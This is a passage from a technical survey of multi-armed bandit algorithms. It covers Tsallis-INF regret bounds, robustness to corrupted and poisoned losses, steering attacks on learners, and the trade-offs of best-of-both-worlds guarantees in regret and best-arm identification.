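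| 1,000,000 | 7,722 | 9,597 | 5,427 | 9,951 |
| 100,000,000 | 65,104 | 95,971 | 7,131 | 13,267 |

At a million rounds, the logarithmic guarantee is only about 30% lower than the square-root one. Most of it, some 3,870, comes from the term 28K ln T, which has nothing to do with the gaps. At 10,000 rounds, both random-data bounds are useless, since playing an inferior arm every time would cost only 1,000. The advantage of the logarithm is large only in the last row. (The adversarial figures may also be slightly too low. The proof as written yields 14K ln T where the theorem has 10K ln T, which would raise 7,722 to about 8,275.)

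Over very long runs the leading terms of the bounds dominate, and those of Tsallis-INF are close to the best possible. On random data, its leading term is at most twice Lai and Robbins's lower bound when the mean losses are near 1/2 and the gaps are small. Against an adversary, it is within a factor of 15 of the adversarial lower bound. Shorter proofs can give much worse constants. Bubeck's proof has C = 10, so its random-data bound for a million rounds is about 124,000, more than the 100,000 that a learner would lose by never playing the best arm.

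### Experiments, and the failure of Thompson sampling

Upper bounds are a poor guide to typical performance, so Zimmert and Seldin also ran both versions of Tsallis-INF against UCB1, Exp3, EXP3++, Broad and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling, introduced in Thompson's 1933 paper, is a standard choice for random data. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean loss, draws one value from each and plays the arm with the lowest draw. Each experiment ran for ten million rounds, with 100 repetitions and several combinations of K and Δ.

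The first experiment used random losses, with a mean of (1 − Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1 + Δ)/2 for the others. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by the reduced-variance version of Tsallis-INF and then the ordinary version. UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++ were grouped well behind these three. Broad has a logarithmic rate, but its constants were so large that the authors ruled it out for practical use. The means were all centred on 1/2, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithms would rank when the means are far from 1/2, as with advertisements that one visitor in a hundred clicks on.

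In the second experiment, the best arm and its lead, Δ, stayed the same, but the general level of the losses changed between phases. In one type of phase, the mean loss was 0 for the best arm and Δ for the rest. In the other, it was 1 − Δ for the best arm and 1 for the rest. The two types alternated, and each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. The regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The other algorithms were hardly affected, and the regret of both versions of Tsallis-INF still grew logarithmically. Zimmert and Seldin believed this was the first demonstration that Thompson sampling can fail in this way.

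For example, suppose a site has shown advertisement A 1,000 times with an average loss of 0.9, and B 20 times with an average loss of 1. The losses then fall to 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Ten more showings of each bring B's average down to 0.70 but A's only to 0.89, because A has far more old data. B now looks better even though A still has the lower loss, and each further showing of B lowers its average again. Importance weighting avoids this error because its estimates cover all rounds.

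Nobody in this experiment was reacting to the learner, and an adversary could not have predicted Thompson sampling's random choices as it can predict UCB1's. Randomising therefore isn't enough to protect a learner whose estimates assume that the losses never shift. Such shifts can also occur when nothing changes in the outside world. In the dueling bandit problem, a system shows two items and learns only which one the user prefers. An item's chance of winning depends on the other item shown, but its advantage over any alternative stays fixed. If a separate learner picks each item, each learner faces an environment much like the one in the second experiment.

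### More than one best arm

The logarithmic bound of Zimmert and Seldin assumes a single best arm. If two arms tie, the proof can leave only one of them out of the sum in the first step. The other has a gap of zero, so the proof subtracts nothing to offset its square root, and the bound goes back to order √T. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that this was a limitation of the proof rather than the algorithm. In a test with 1,000 repetitions, one inferior arm had a mean loss of 9/16 and all the others had 7/16. Adding copies of the best arm lowered the regret.

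*Parameter-Free Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms with Hybrid Data-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, 2021) confirmed the suspicion by proving that the unchanged algorithm has logarithmic regret even with ties. The proof depended on the particular form of the square-root regulariser. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Liu and Luo, 2023) extended the result to the log-barrier, Shannon's entropy and every power in between, adding a small amount of log-barrier in each case.

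Their method also lets the learner use powers other than 1/2 without knowing the gaps. Each arm gets its own learning rate, which the algorithm computes from the probabilities it gave that arm in earlier rounds. A learner plays arms with large gaps less often, so these probabilities can stand in for the unknown gaps. At power 1/2 the formula no longer depends on the past probabilities, and the learning rate is again of order 1/√t for every arm. Power 1/2 still has the best guarantees for ordinary bandits. Against an adversary, the regret bound for every other fixed power is larger by a factor of √(log T). With Shannon's entropy, the regret is of order log² T on random data and √(KT) log T against an adversary.

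### When the best arm loses little

Tsallis-INF's adversarial bound grows with the number of rounds, as √(KT), even if the best arm rarely incurs a loss. With K = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and a best arm whose total loss L* is 10,000, √(KT) is about 3,160, but √(K L*) is only about 316. Broad's guarantee already depended on L*, with an extra factor of √(log T) that brings it to about 1,180 in this example, ignoring constants.

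*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...* (Zhang, October 2026) removed this factor. Its algorithm starts from Tsallis-INF and replaces the learning rate of order 1/√t with 1/√(K + the learner's total loss so far), so the learner keeps adapting quickly for as long as its losses are small.

That change alone isn't enough, because some arms have very low probabilities. If an adversary gives a loss of 1 only to an arm with a probability of 0.0001, the learner's expected loss in that round is 0.0001. The corresponding noise term in the regret bound is proportional to the square root, 0.01, which is a hundred times as large. Zhang's algorithm therefore shifts probability away from rarely played arms and may temporarily set the rarest arms' probabilities to zero. It also adds a small amount to the denominator when it divides a loss by a probability, which makes the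 estimates slightly too low on average but much less noisy.

The resulting regret is of order √(K L*) + K against an adversary and Σ log T / Δ(a) on random data with a unique best arm, and the algorithm doesn't need to know T or L* in advance. The advance is mainly theoretical for now, because the constants in Zhang's proof are large. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, they put the random-data bound above 2.8 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

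## What if the environment is mostly random but partly corrupted?

Most data streams fall somewhere between purely random and wholly adversarial. A restaurant recommendation site receives mostly honest reviews and a few fake ones from competitors, and an advertising platform serves mostly genuine visitors and a few bots that commit click fraud. The corruption can also be innocent, as when construction next door temporarily spoils a restaurant's terrace. A learner that treats such a stream as adversarial gets only a regret bound of order √T, even if just a few losses are false. Lykouris and colleagues wanted a guarantee that worsens gradually as the share of false data grows.

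### The corruption budget

In their model, each round has four steps.

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. Chance draws a loss for every arm, as in a stochastic environment.
3. An adversary sees these losses, the learner's probabilities and its earlier choices, and may change any of the losses to another value between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm, then incurs and observes the altered loss.

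The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's loss, whether or not the learner plays that arm. The corruption budget C limits the total over the run:

Σₜ maxₐ |altered ℓₜ(a) − original ℓₜ(a)| ≤ C

Suppose one visitor in ten clicks on an advertisement. Hiding every click for 10,000 rounds uses about 1,000 of the budget C, because in the other roughly 9,000 rounds there is no click to hide. The learner isn't told C, which can range from 0, where the environment is stochastic, to T, where the adversary can choose every loss.

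### How early corruption removes the best arm

Active arm elimination is closely related to UCB1. It plays the arms in turn and gives each arm's average loss a margin of error of √(ln(2KT/δ) / n), where n is the number of times that arm has been played and δ is a small failure probability. When one arm's average loss exceeds another's by more than the sum of their margins, the algorithm permanently discards the worse arm.

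Suppose a site chooses between two advertisements, A and B, with mean losses of 0.5 and 0.6, over a million rounds with δ = 0.01. On clean data, the algorithm needs about 7,900 plays of each to discard B. But if an adversary makes every observed loss 1 for A and 0 for B, the algorithm discards A after only 80 plays of each. The adversary knows which advertisement will be shown, so it needs to alter only one loss per round, and the total corruption is about 88. The site then shows B for the rest of the run, which adds nearly 100,000 to its total loss compared with showing A. The number of corrupted rounds needed grows only with log T, because the margins contain ln T.

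If the learner knew C, it could add C/n to each margin, because corruption can't shift an average of n losses by more than that. It would then keep the best arm. However, the wider margins slow the learner down even when nobody alters the losses. With C = 1,000, it would need about 37,000 plays of each advertisement to discard B, instead of 7,900.

### Slow layers that overrule fast ones

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this problem by running about log T copies of the elimination algorithm, called layers, in parallel. Each layer keeps its own averages and its own list of discarded arms. In each round the learner picks one layer at random, choosing layer 2 with probability 1/4, layer 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and layer 1 the rest of the time. The learner plays an arm selected by that layer and uses the result to update only that layer.

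The adversary must alter the losses before the learner picks a layer, so a layer that runs once in 128 rounds receives on average 1/128 of the corruption. If C is 100, that share is less than 1, and slightly wider margins are enough to allow for it. A layer chosen less often therefore learns more slowly but is harder to mislead.

When a layer discards an arm, all faster layers must discard it too. Suppose corruption has made layer 1 discard A, the better advertisement. Layer 1 shows B until a slower layer discards B, which removes it from layer 1 as well. Layer 1 then has no arms left, so whenever the learner picks it, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one, and that arm is A.

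With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ_{a≠a*} (K · C · log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

On clean data this bound is of order log² T / Δ, which is larger than UCB1's by a factor of log T. Its weakness is that it multiplies C by K, by logarithms and by 1/Δ. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and C = 100, the analysis relies on the layer that runs once in 128 rounds. That layer needs about 550 plays of each arm, which takes some 140,000 rounds, and the proof has to allow for the faster layers playing the wrong arm all that time. A corruption of 100 could therefore lead to a regret of about 70,000.

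### Giving bad arms another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed most of these factors with an algorithm that never discards an arm. The algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in epochs of increasing length.

1. At the start of an epoch, take each arm's estimated gap Δ̂ from the previous epoch.
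2. Play the arms in random order, each about λ/Δ̂² times, where λ is a large constant times a slowly growing logarithm.
3. Estimate the gaps afresh from this epoch's losses alone. No estimate may fall below a floor, which halves with each epoch.

The arm that looks best gets about four times as many plays in each new epoch. Arms that look bad keep getting a small number of plays, so a good arm can recover after corruption makes it look bad. In the proof, the effect of an epoch's corruption on later gap estimates shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch, while the number of plays that depend on those estimates grows by a factor of four. The regret caused by that corruption therefore halves each epoch, and the total stays within a constant multiple of KC.

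The resulting bound is of order KC + Σ log² T / Δ(a) and holds with high probability. Corruption now adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. But the constants are large. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 10,600, so the first epoch lasts more than 21,000 rounds.

This algorithm can actually incur the factor K. If the adversary spends C making the best arm look as bad as the others for one whole epoch, the algorithm plays each arm about C times in the next epoch, which can be K times as long as usual. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) prevents this with a variant, BARBAT, that fixes the length of every epoch in advance. This reduces the corruption term in the expected regret from KC to C, but adds a term of order K log²(1/Δ) / Δ, which doesn't grow with T. With ten arms and C = 1,000, the corruption term falls from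 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants.

### Tsallis-INF under corruption

Tsallis-INF needs no modification. Corruption can lower its regret by at most 2C compared with the formula for random losses, so the self-bounding proof goes through with an error of 2C. The proof can also give that formula a weight λ between 0 and 1. Apart from smaller terms, the pseudo-regret is then at most S/λ + 2λC, where S is roughly Σ ln T / Δ(a). If C is large enough, the best choice of λ makes this 2√(2SC). Zimmert and Seldin therefore obtain a bound of order

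Σ_{a≠a*} log T / Δ(a) + √(C · Σ_{a≠a*} log T / Δ(a))

The bound requires a single best arm before corruption. The uncorrupted losses may drift as long as the gaps between arms stay fixed. The analyses of layered elimination and BARBAR don't allow this drift.

For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the reduced-variance version's bound is about 990 with no corruption, 1,180 with C = 100 and 2,000 with C = 1,000. Once C exceeds about 3,800, the algorithm's bound against any adversary, about 3,120, is lower.

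### Which losses count

A regret that grows with √C, where C is the total amount of corruption, is compatible with two proofs that regret must grow in proportion to C, because the results measure regret differently. They differ in which losses they count and in whether they average over runs.

Gupta and colleagues prove their lower bound for regret on the original losses. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. For the first 2C rounds, the adversary flips a coin each time to decide whether to swap the two losses. This uses C of corruption on average and hides which arm is better, so the learner must expect to play the worse arm in about half of those rounds, which adds about C to its regret. Knowing C in advance doesn't help. On the altered losses, however, both arms have an average loss of 1/2 during those rounds, so neither choice adds any pseudo-regret.

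Measuring regret on the original losses instead of the altered ones changes it by at most about 2C. For Tsallis-INF with C = 1,000, the bound of 2,000 on the altered losses becomes about 4,000 on the original ones. The bounds for layered elimination and BARBAR already contain a term at least as large as C, so they hold for both measures, up to constants.

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a linear lower bound on the altered losses, but it concerns individual runs. An algorithm with regret of order log T / Δ on random data can play the worse of two arms only about log T / Δ² times. If we divide the run into stretches, each twice as long as everything before it, there are about log T stretches, so in at least one of them the learner plays the worse arm only a constant number of times on average. Suppose that stretch begins at round C, and the neglected arm is better by Δ from then on. (In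 the model, this arm was the best all along, and the adversary hid this for the first C rounds.) By round C the learner is ahead of the neglected arm by about ΔC. With constant probability it fails to detect the change during the next 2C rounds and loses about 2ΔC, which leaves a regret of about ΔC.

In other runs the learner notices early and stays ahead of the benchmark, so its regret is negative. Pseudo-regret averages over both kinds of run, so it can grow more slowly than C.

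| Result | Order of regret | Losses counted | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination | Σ (KC log T + log T) log T / Δ(a) | altered or original | high probability |
| BARBAR | KC + Σ log² T / Δ(a) | altered or original | high probability |
| Tsallis-INF | Σ log T / Δ(a) + √(C Σ log T / Δ(a)) | altered | pseudo-regret |
| Tsallis-INF | Σ log T / Δ(a) + C | original | pseudo-regret |
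| Lower bound for every algorithm | C | original | pseudo-regret |
| Lower bound for algorithms with log T / Δ regret on random data | C, for some values of C | altered | constant probability |

Whether the original or the altered losses should count depends on what the corruption is. Gupta and colleagues argue that a platform fighting click fraud cares about its genuine visitors, so the original losses should count. Exp3's √T bound holds for any amount of corruption, but only on the altered losses, where gains from fake visitors can cancel out losses on real ones. Construction noise, by contrast, does spoil the meal, so the altered losses should count in that case.

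When regret is measured on the original losses, the best achievable growth is log T + C if the number of arms and the gaps are fixed. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves this rate for the SAMBA algorithm. Tsallis-INF already achieved this rate for problems with a single best arm, as the table shows, but SAMBA takes less computation because it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in every round.

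### Other regimes between random and adversarial

Partial corruption can also be described by a limit that grows with time instead of a fixed budget. For EXP3++, Seldin and Slivkins allow the adversary to change up to tΔ/4 observations of an arm by round t. If the gap Δ is 0.1, the adversary can make up to 25,000 changes in a million rounds, and Tsallis-INF's corruption bound is of no use at that level. But the adversary can change at most two observations in the first 100 rounds, which rules out the early attack that defeats elimination.

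Seldin and Slivkins also defined an adversarial regime with a gap, in which the losses are arbitrary but, after some unknown round, one arm's total loss stays clearly below the others'. Zimmert and Seldin thought they had proved logarithmic regret for Tsallis-INF in both regimes, but later found that the proof was wrong and listed the question as open. Their argument requires the best arm to have an advantage in each round, but in these regimes, its advantage is guaranteed only in the running totals.

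Lykouris and colleagues sketch a version of layered elimination that also protects against a fully adversarial environment by using SAPO as its slowest layer. The designer picks an exponent a below 1/2. The pseudo-regret is then of order C, up to logarithms, if the corruption C is at most T^a, and of order T^(a + 1/2) otherwise. For a million rounds and a = 1/4, the bound grows linearly with corruption up to about 32, and the worst-case bound rises from 1,000 to about 32,000.

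### What it costs to steer a learner

An attacker may want the learner to choose a particular arm, such as the attacker's own product, and may care little about regret. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the learner played and the resulting loss, and can change that loss before the learner observes it. The paper measures the size of an attack by summing these changes.

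An attacker who doesn't know the arms' means can provably make two standard algorithms choose an inferior target arm in all but about log T rounds, while changing the rewards by a total of order log T. One is a version of UCB. The other is ε-greedy, which plays the arm with the best average except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. In a simulation with two arms, ε-greedy played the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with the attack and 6 without it. UCB played the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds with the attack and in only 156 without it. The theorems allow changes of any size, so they don't directly cover losses confined to the range from 0 to 1.

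*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) extended the result to stochastic algorithms in general, including ones unknown to the attacker. Steering takes so little corruption because the learner is efficient. Once the altered losses make the target look best, the learner faces what appears to be an ordinary problem in which the target is the best arm. Its regret guarantee then limits how often it plays any other arm, and the attacker has to alter losses only in those rounds.

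The same reasoning applies to algorithms built for adversarial losses. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) studied attacks on any algorithm whose regret is of order T^α, with α between 1/2 and 1. The attacker must keep the losses between 0 and 1 and needs to know α, but not the algorithm. If the target's loss always stays a fixed distance below 1, the attacker can steer the algorithm with a total change to the losses of order T^α. Without that condition, the total is at most of order T^((1+α)/2). For an algorithm with √T regret, such as Exp3, these totals are of order √T and T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou also proved that no attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm can always keep the total below order T^α. This lower bound matches the upper bound when the target's loss stays a fixed distance below 1, but leaves a gap in the general case.

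In their experiments with two arms and a million rounds, the target arm had a loss of 0.5 in every round and the other arm a loss of 0. Exp3 chose the target in 1.5% of rounds without the attack and in 98.5% with it. The attack changed the losses by a total of about 14,500, or 0.015 per round. When the target's loss was 1 in every round, the worst possible, Exp3 still chose it in 92.4% of rounds under attack, but the total change rose to 114,000.

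### Why steering doesn't contradict robustness

The robustness theorems count every change the adversary makes to an arm's loss, even in rounds when the learner doesn't play that arm, while the steering theorems count only changes to the arm played. Suppose an attacker wants advertisement A to look worse by 0.2 throughout a million rounds, and the learner plays A in only 1,500 of them. Jun and colleagues would put the total corruption at 300. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary must act before the learner draws an arm, so the total is 200,000. A bound proportional to C is then too large to be useful.

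Whether random sampling protects the learner also depends on the order of moves. Layered elimination relies on the adversary not knowing which layer will run. An attacker who waits to see the chosen arm can alter every play of A in every layer, so the slow layers no longer receive only a small share of the corruption. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls the two models fundamentally different for this reason, even though their definitions of the budget look similar.

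The wider margins for a known C still work against the later-moving attacker, because their proof uses only the fact that the changes to the observed losses add up to at most C. However, they raise the regret on clean data to order C. Some increase is unavoidable, since an attacker with a budget of about log T can steer a learner that plays inferior arms only log T times on clean data. To resist a larger budget, the learner has to play apparently bad arms so often that steering it would exceed that budget. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studies this problem for linear bandits, with both known and unknown budgets, and *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) does so for Thompson sampling.

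Ma and Zhou tested a robust version of Exp3 that assumes an attack budget in advance. In the harder of the two problems above, assuming a budget of T^0.9, or about 250,000, cut the target's share from 92.4% to 50.7% and raised the total corruption the attacker used to 515,000. But an algorithm that assumes such a large budget no longer has a regret guarantee of order √T.

Which model is more realistic depends on how the attacker gets in. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* argues that a malicious user sees the recommendation before giving feedback, which supports the model in which the attacker moves second. Bots in click fraud, the leading example of Lykouris and colleagues, also see the recommendation first. But a bot controls only its own visits, while the steering theorems assume an attacker who moves second and can alter the outcome of any round, including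 those with genuine visitors. Jun and colleagues had in mind someone with access to the system that matches each reward to the arm that produced it.

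## What must a learner give up to be protected in both environments?

A learner that prepares for both environments performs worse than an algorithm designed for only one of them, and how much worse depends on the guarantee. For pseudo-regret, which averages over many runs, it gives up a constant factor. For a guarantee that holds in nearly every run, it gives up an extra factor of log T on random data. If the task is to name the best arm at the end, no algorithm can match the best possible rates in both environments.

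### Constant factors

On random data with mean losses near 1/2 and small gaps between them, Tsallis-INF's regret bound over long runs is at most twice Lai and Robbins's lower bound. Zimmert and Seldin call this "arguably a small price" for robustness, and leave open whether a learner could be robust without it.

The factor is larger when the means are far from 1/2. For an inferior arm, Lai and Robbins's bound is Δ ln T / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one observation helps to tell the arm's losses from those of the best arm. For means near 1/2, D is about 2Δ², so the bound is ln T / (2Δ), half of Tsallis-INF's ln T / Δ. But if 2% of visitors click on advertisement A and 1% on B, each observation is more informative because clicks are rare. D is then about 0.0031, whereas 2Δ² is 0.0002, and the lower bound is only about 3.2 ln T. The corresponding term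 in Tsallis-INF's guarantee is 100 ln T, or 31 times as much. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) notes that KL-UCB, a relative of UCB1 that uses D in its estimates, attains the lower bound on such data. A site that could be sure its visitors behaved randomly would have good reason to prefer KL-UCB.

Against an adversary the factor is less than 15, but little of it comes from protecting the learner in both environments, because algorithms designed only for adversarial losses had only slightly better guarantees. Tsallis-INF's bound of about 2√(KT) was the tightest that Zimmert and Seldin knew of for a learner that doesn't know the horizon. Knowing the horizon lowers the 2 to √2.

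### How a learner misses a change

A learner with logarithmic regret on random data can explore very little, and Auer and Chiang proved that this makes some failures unavoidable. Suppose a learner's pseudo-regret is at most C(log T)^β, with β below 2, on every random problem with two arms and a gap of 1/8. Then for any α below 1, any ε above 0 and large enough T, an oblivious adversary can make the learner's regret at least T^α/8 − 4√(T log T) with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T². The regret can therefore be almost linear in T, with a probability that falls more slowly than any fixed positive power of 1/T.

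The proof starts from a random problem and makes an arm better while the learner rarely chooses it, as in the proof of Lykouris and colleagues' lower bound for corrupted data.

1. Let arm 1 have a loss of 1/2 in every round. Let arm 2 have a loss of 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 otherwise, so that arm 2 is worse by 1/8.
2. Divide the run into phases. The first lasts T^α rounds, and each later phase is three times as long as the one before. The number of phases grows in proportion to log T.
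3. Find a neglected phase. Each play of arm 2 costs 1/8, so the learner can afford only about 8C(log T)^β plays in total. In at least one phase, it must therefore average no more than a constant times (log T)^(β−1).
4. From the start of that phase until the end of the run, lower arm 2's probability of a loss to 3/8. Arm 2 is now better by 1/8.
5. Bound the chance that the learner misses the change. If it plays arm 2 m times in the phase, the chance that the results look like those of the old arm is roughly e^(−cm) for some constant c. Since β − 1 is below 1, m grows more slowly than log T, so this chance falls more slowly than any power of 1/T.
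6. Add up the regret. While arm 2 was bad, the learner gained 1/8 per round on it by playing arm 1. But the neglected phase is more than twice as long as all earlier phases together, so these gains cover less than half of what the learner loses by missing the change.

The adversary has to know the algorithm in order to find the neglected phase, but it doesn't need to see the learner's choices.

For example, suppose there are a million rounds, with four phases ending at rounds 10,000, 40,000, 130,000 and 400,000 and an incomplete fifth phase filling the rest. If the learner plays arm 2 with probability 32/t in round t for as long as the arm looks inferior, its pseudo-regret on the random problem is about 4 ln T, or 55, which is close to Lai and Robbins's lower bound.

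This learner plays arm 2 about 36 times in the fourth phase. On average, 22.5 of those plays bring a loss if arm 2 stays bad, and 13.5 if it improves at the start of the phase. In about one run in 840, the improved arm still produces 23 or more losses by chance, so the learner has no sign that anything has changed. By round 400,000, it has had 33,750 more losses in this phase than it would have had by always playing arm 2, after having 16,250 fewer in the earlier phases. Its regret is therefore 17,500, compared with a √T of 1,000. Even if it switches to arm 2 for the remaining 600,000 rounds, it can't make up the difference.

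A learner that explored four times as much would miss this change at most about once in 100 million runs. The theorem still applies to such a learner, but only over much longer runs. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the proof requires a horizon of more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ rounds even for a learner with pseudo-regret 4 ln T. The theorem limits what any algorithm can guarantee as T grows, but it is little help in estimating how often a given algorithm fails in practice.

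### How negative regret hides the failure

The theorem is compatible with the √T pseudo-regret of SAPO and Tsallis-INF because regret can be negative in most other runs, which SAPO's proof also relies on. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a loss of order T^0.9 with a probability of order T^(−0.1) contributes about T^0.8 to the average, which would exceed √T if negative regret did not offset it. Suppose the learner in the example notices the change 60,000 rounds into the fourth phase, after about 12 plays of arm 2, and switches. It has lost 7,500 relative to arm 2 in those rounds but had gained 16,250 before them, so its regret is −8,750. Many such runs more than offset a regret of 17,500 in one run in 840.

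An adaptive adversary can remove this compensation. It improves arm 2 at the same point and then counts how often the learner plays it. If the count stays low, arm 2 stays good and the learner loses as before. If the learner starts playing arm 2 often, the adversary makes the arm bad again. Arm 1 then has the lower total loss, and because the learner has played it in almost every round, the learner's regret is close to zero instead of −8,750. Without that negative regret to offset the failures, the expected regret is at least T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T), which eventually exceeds any multiple of √T if α − ε is above 1/2. At a million rounds the effect is still small, because a regret of 17,500 in one run in 840 adds only about 21 to the average.

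Pseudo-regret is small even when the learner fails this way, because it compares the learner with arm 1, the better arm on average under the adaptive adversary, and the learner does about as well as arm 1. Expected regret does reflect the failure, because it compares the learner with the best arm in hindsight, which is arm 2 in the failed runs. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) points out that, in general, a bound on the expected regret against each arm separately doesn't bound the expected regret against whichever arm turns out best.

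Against an oblivious adversary, expected regret and pseudo-regret coincide, so the problem shows up only in guarantees for individual runs. Even a learner that prepares only for an adversary must accept a larger regret bound to get such a guarantee. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) studies the regret that a learner exceeds with some small probability δ. For any algorithm, this regret is at least of order √(KT ln(1/δ)) on some losses. For an algorithm whose expected regret is always of order √(KT), the lower bound rises to order √(KT) · ln(1/δ). With δ at one in a million, the two bounds are about 3.7 and 13.8 times √(KT), ignoring constants, which is a mild increase compared with almost linear regret.

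### What one more logarithm buys

In the example, the learner would need about 108 plays of arm 2 in the phase, instead of 36, to keep the chance of missing the change below one in a million. In general, a failure probability of 1/T requires a number of plays proportional to log T in every phase. SAO's extra logarithm comes from retesting discarded arms this often.

For two arms, Bubeck and Slivkins proved that SAO's regret bounds in both environments also hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T. SAO has an extra logarithmic factor in its regret on random data, but it therefore has protection that no algorithm with log T regret on random data can have.

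| Guarantee against an adversary | Lowest possible growth of regret on random data |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-regret of about √T, any adversary | log T |
| Expected regret of about √T, oblivious adversary | log T |
| Expected regret of about √T, adaptive adversary | log² T |
| Regret of about √T in nearly every run | log² T |

The table assumes a fixed number of arms and fixed gaps, and "about" allows for logarithmic factors. Auer and Chiang's theorem rules out every power of log T below 2, and Lee and colleagues showed for linear bandits that a small multiple of log² T isn't enough either. If the multiple is too small, some adversary causes a regret of at least T^γ Δ/6 with probability at least T^(−γ/4)/4. Here γ can be any number between 0 and 1, and how small the multiple must be depends on γ. The regret bounds of their own algorithm, which grow as log² T on random data, hold with high probability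 in both environments, so one extra logarithm is enough.

Operators often want a learner never to do much worse than a baseline policy that already works acceptably, such as a hand-tuned recommendation rule. Meeting this requirement can add further logarithmic factors to the learner's regret. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Even-Dar and colleagues that a learner with regret of order √T against the best arm can't also keep its regret against every such baseline logarithmic, even if there are only two arms and the learner sees both losses in every round. Hu and colleagues present an algorithm, DUET, that avoids this limit by accepting logarithmic factors on top of √T. Its expected regret against the baseline is of order log T, and on random data with a unique best action its regret grows as a power of log T.

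DUET needs a baseline that plays every arm with some positive probability, so that following the baseline also provides information about the alternatives. Hu and colleagues prove that without this condition, logarithmic regret against the baseline can force regret of order T / log T against the best action.

### Naming the best arm

In best-arm identification, the learner plays for T rounds and then names the arm it estimates to have the lowest total loss. The only measure of performance is the probability of naming the wrong arm. Unlike with regret, gains from earlier rounds can't offset a wrong answer.

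*Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for random losses and an oblivious adversary. The paper first appeared in 2018, and the 2026 version corrects the proof of its impossibility theorem and adds computer-checked proofs of the main results. Against an adversary, the best possible strategy is essentially to play all arms uniformly at random. On random data, a learner does better by gradually dropping the arms that look worst, but this exposes it to the same early attack as active arm elimination.

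In each case, the probability of error falls roughly as e^(−T/H), where H measures the difficulty of the problem. Doubling H means that the learner needs twice as many rounds for the same reliability. Rank the arms from best to worst, let Δ(k) be the gap of the arm ranked k, and let Δ(1) be the gap between the best two arms. The three measures are

- H_SR = maxₖ k / Δ(k)², for a learner that prepares only for random data
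- H_BOB = maxₖ k / (Δ(1) · Δ(k)), for random data and a learner that must also withstand an adversary
- H_UNIF = K / Δ(1)², for uniform play.

H_BOB always lies between the other two. Where it lies depends on the pattern of gaps, as three of the paper's test problems show.

| Arms | Gaps of the inferior arms | H_SR | H_BOB | H_UNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | all 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | one of 0.02, the rest 0.13 | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
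| 100 | from 0.025 to 0.177, growing as the square root of the rank | 3,200 | 22,627 | 160,000 |

When the gaps are equal, a robust learner gives up nothing, because uniform play does as well as any other strategy. In the last row, H_BOB is about seven times H_SR, so a robust learner would need about seven times as many rounds in a random environment as a specialist, ignoring constants and logarithms. Uniform play would need 50 times as many as the specialist.

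The proof compares two environments that a learner can hardly tell apart. In the random one, arm X is slightly better than all the others throughout. In the adversarial one, X is much worse at first and then improves to the level it has in the random one. For gaps like those in the last row, the bad period lasts about 28% of the run, which is long enough for another arm, Y, to have the lowest total loss even though X is better for the rest of the run.

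After the bad period the environments are identical, so only plays of X during that period help the learner distinguish them. The learner has 100 arms and can't play them all often, so at least one of the 51 arms ranked 50 to 100 gets no more than 2% of the plays in this period on average. The proof takes that arm as X. A learner that names X very reliably in the random environment will then often name X in the adversarial one too, where the right answer is Y. If its error on the random problem is below e^(−2048T/H_BOB)/64, its error on some adversarial problem is at least 1/16, however long the run.

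For problems like the last row, H_BOB exceeds H_SR by a factor of √(K/2). With the constants as proved, including the 2048, that factor is large enough to rule out the specialist's rate only when there are several billion arms. The sevenfold increase at 100 arms is therefore a ratio between two measures of difficulty, not a proven minimum for what a learner must give up.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give an algorithm, P1, whose error on random data matches H_BOB up to logarithmic factors. In each round it ranks the arms by their estimated total losses and plays the arm ranked k with probability proportional to 1/k. Every arm therefore keeps some chance of being played, and against an adversary the difficulty is only about log K times that of uniform play. With 100 arms, the logarithmic factors in P1's guarantee for random data outweigh its advantage over uniform play. In simulations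 on random data, however, the error rates of P1, a specialist algorithm and uniform play closely followed the three difficulty measures.

### Average regret or rare failures

How much these sacrifices matter depends partly on how many times the learner will run. A company that uses separate learners for thousands of advertising campaigns can offset a rare failure with gains elsewhere. For this company, pseudo-regret is a sensible measure, and protection is worth a constant-factor increase in regret. An operator with one long run has no other runs to offset a failure.

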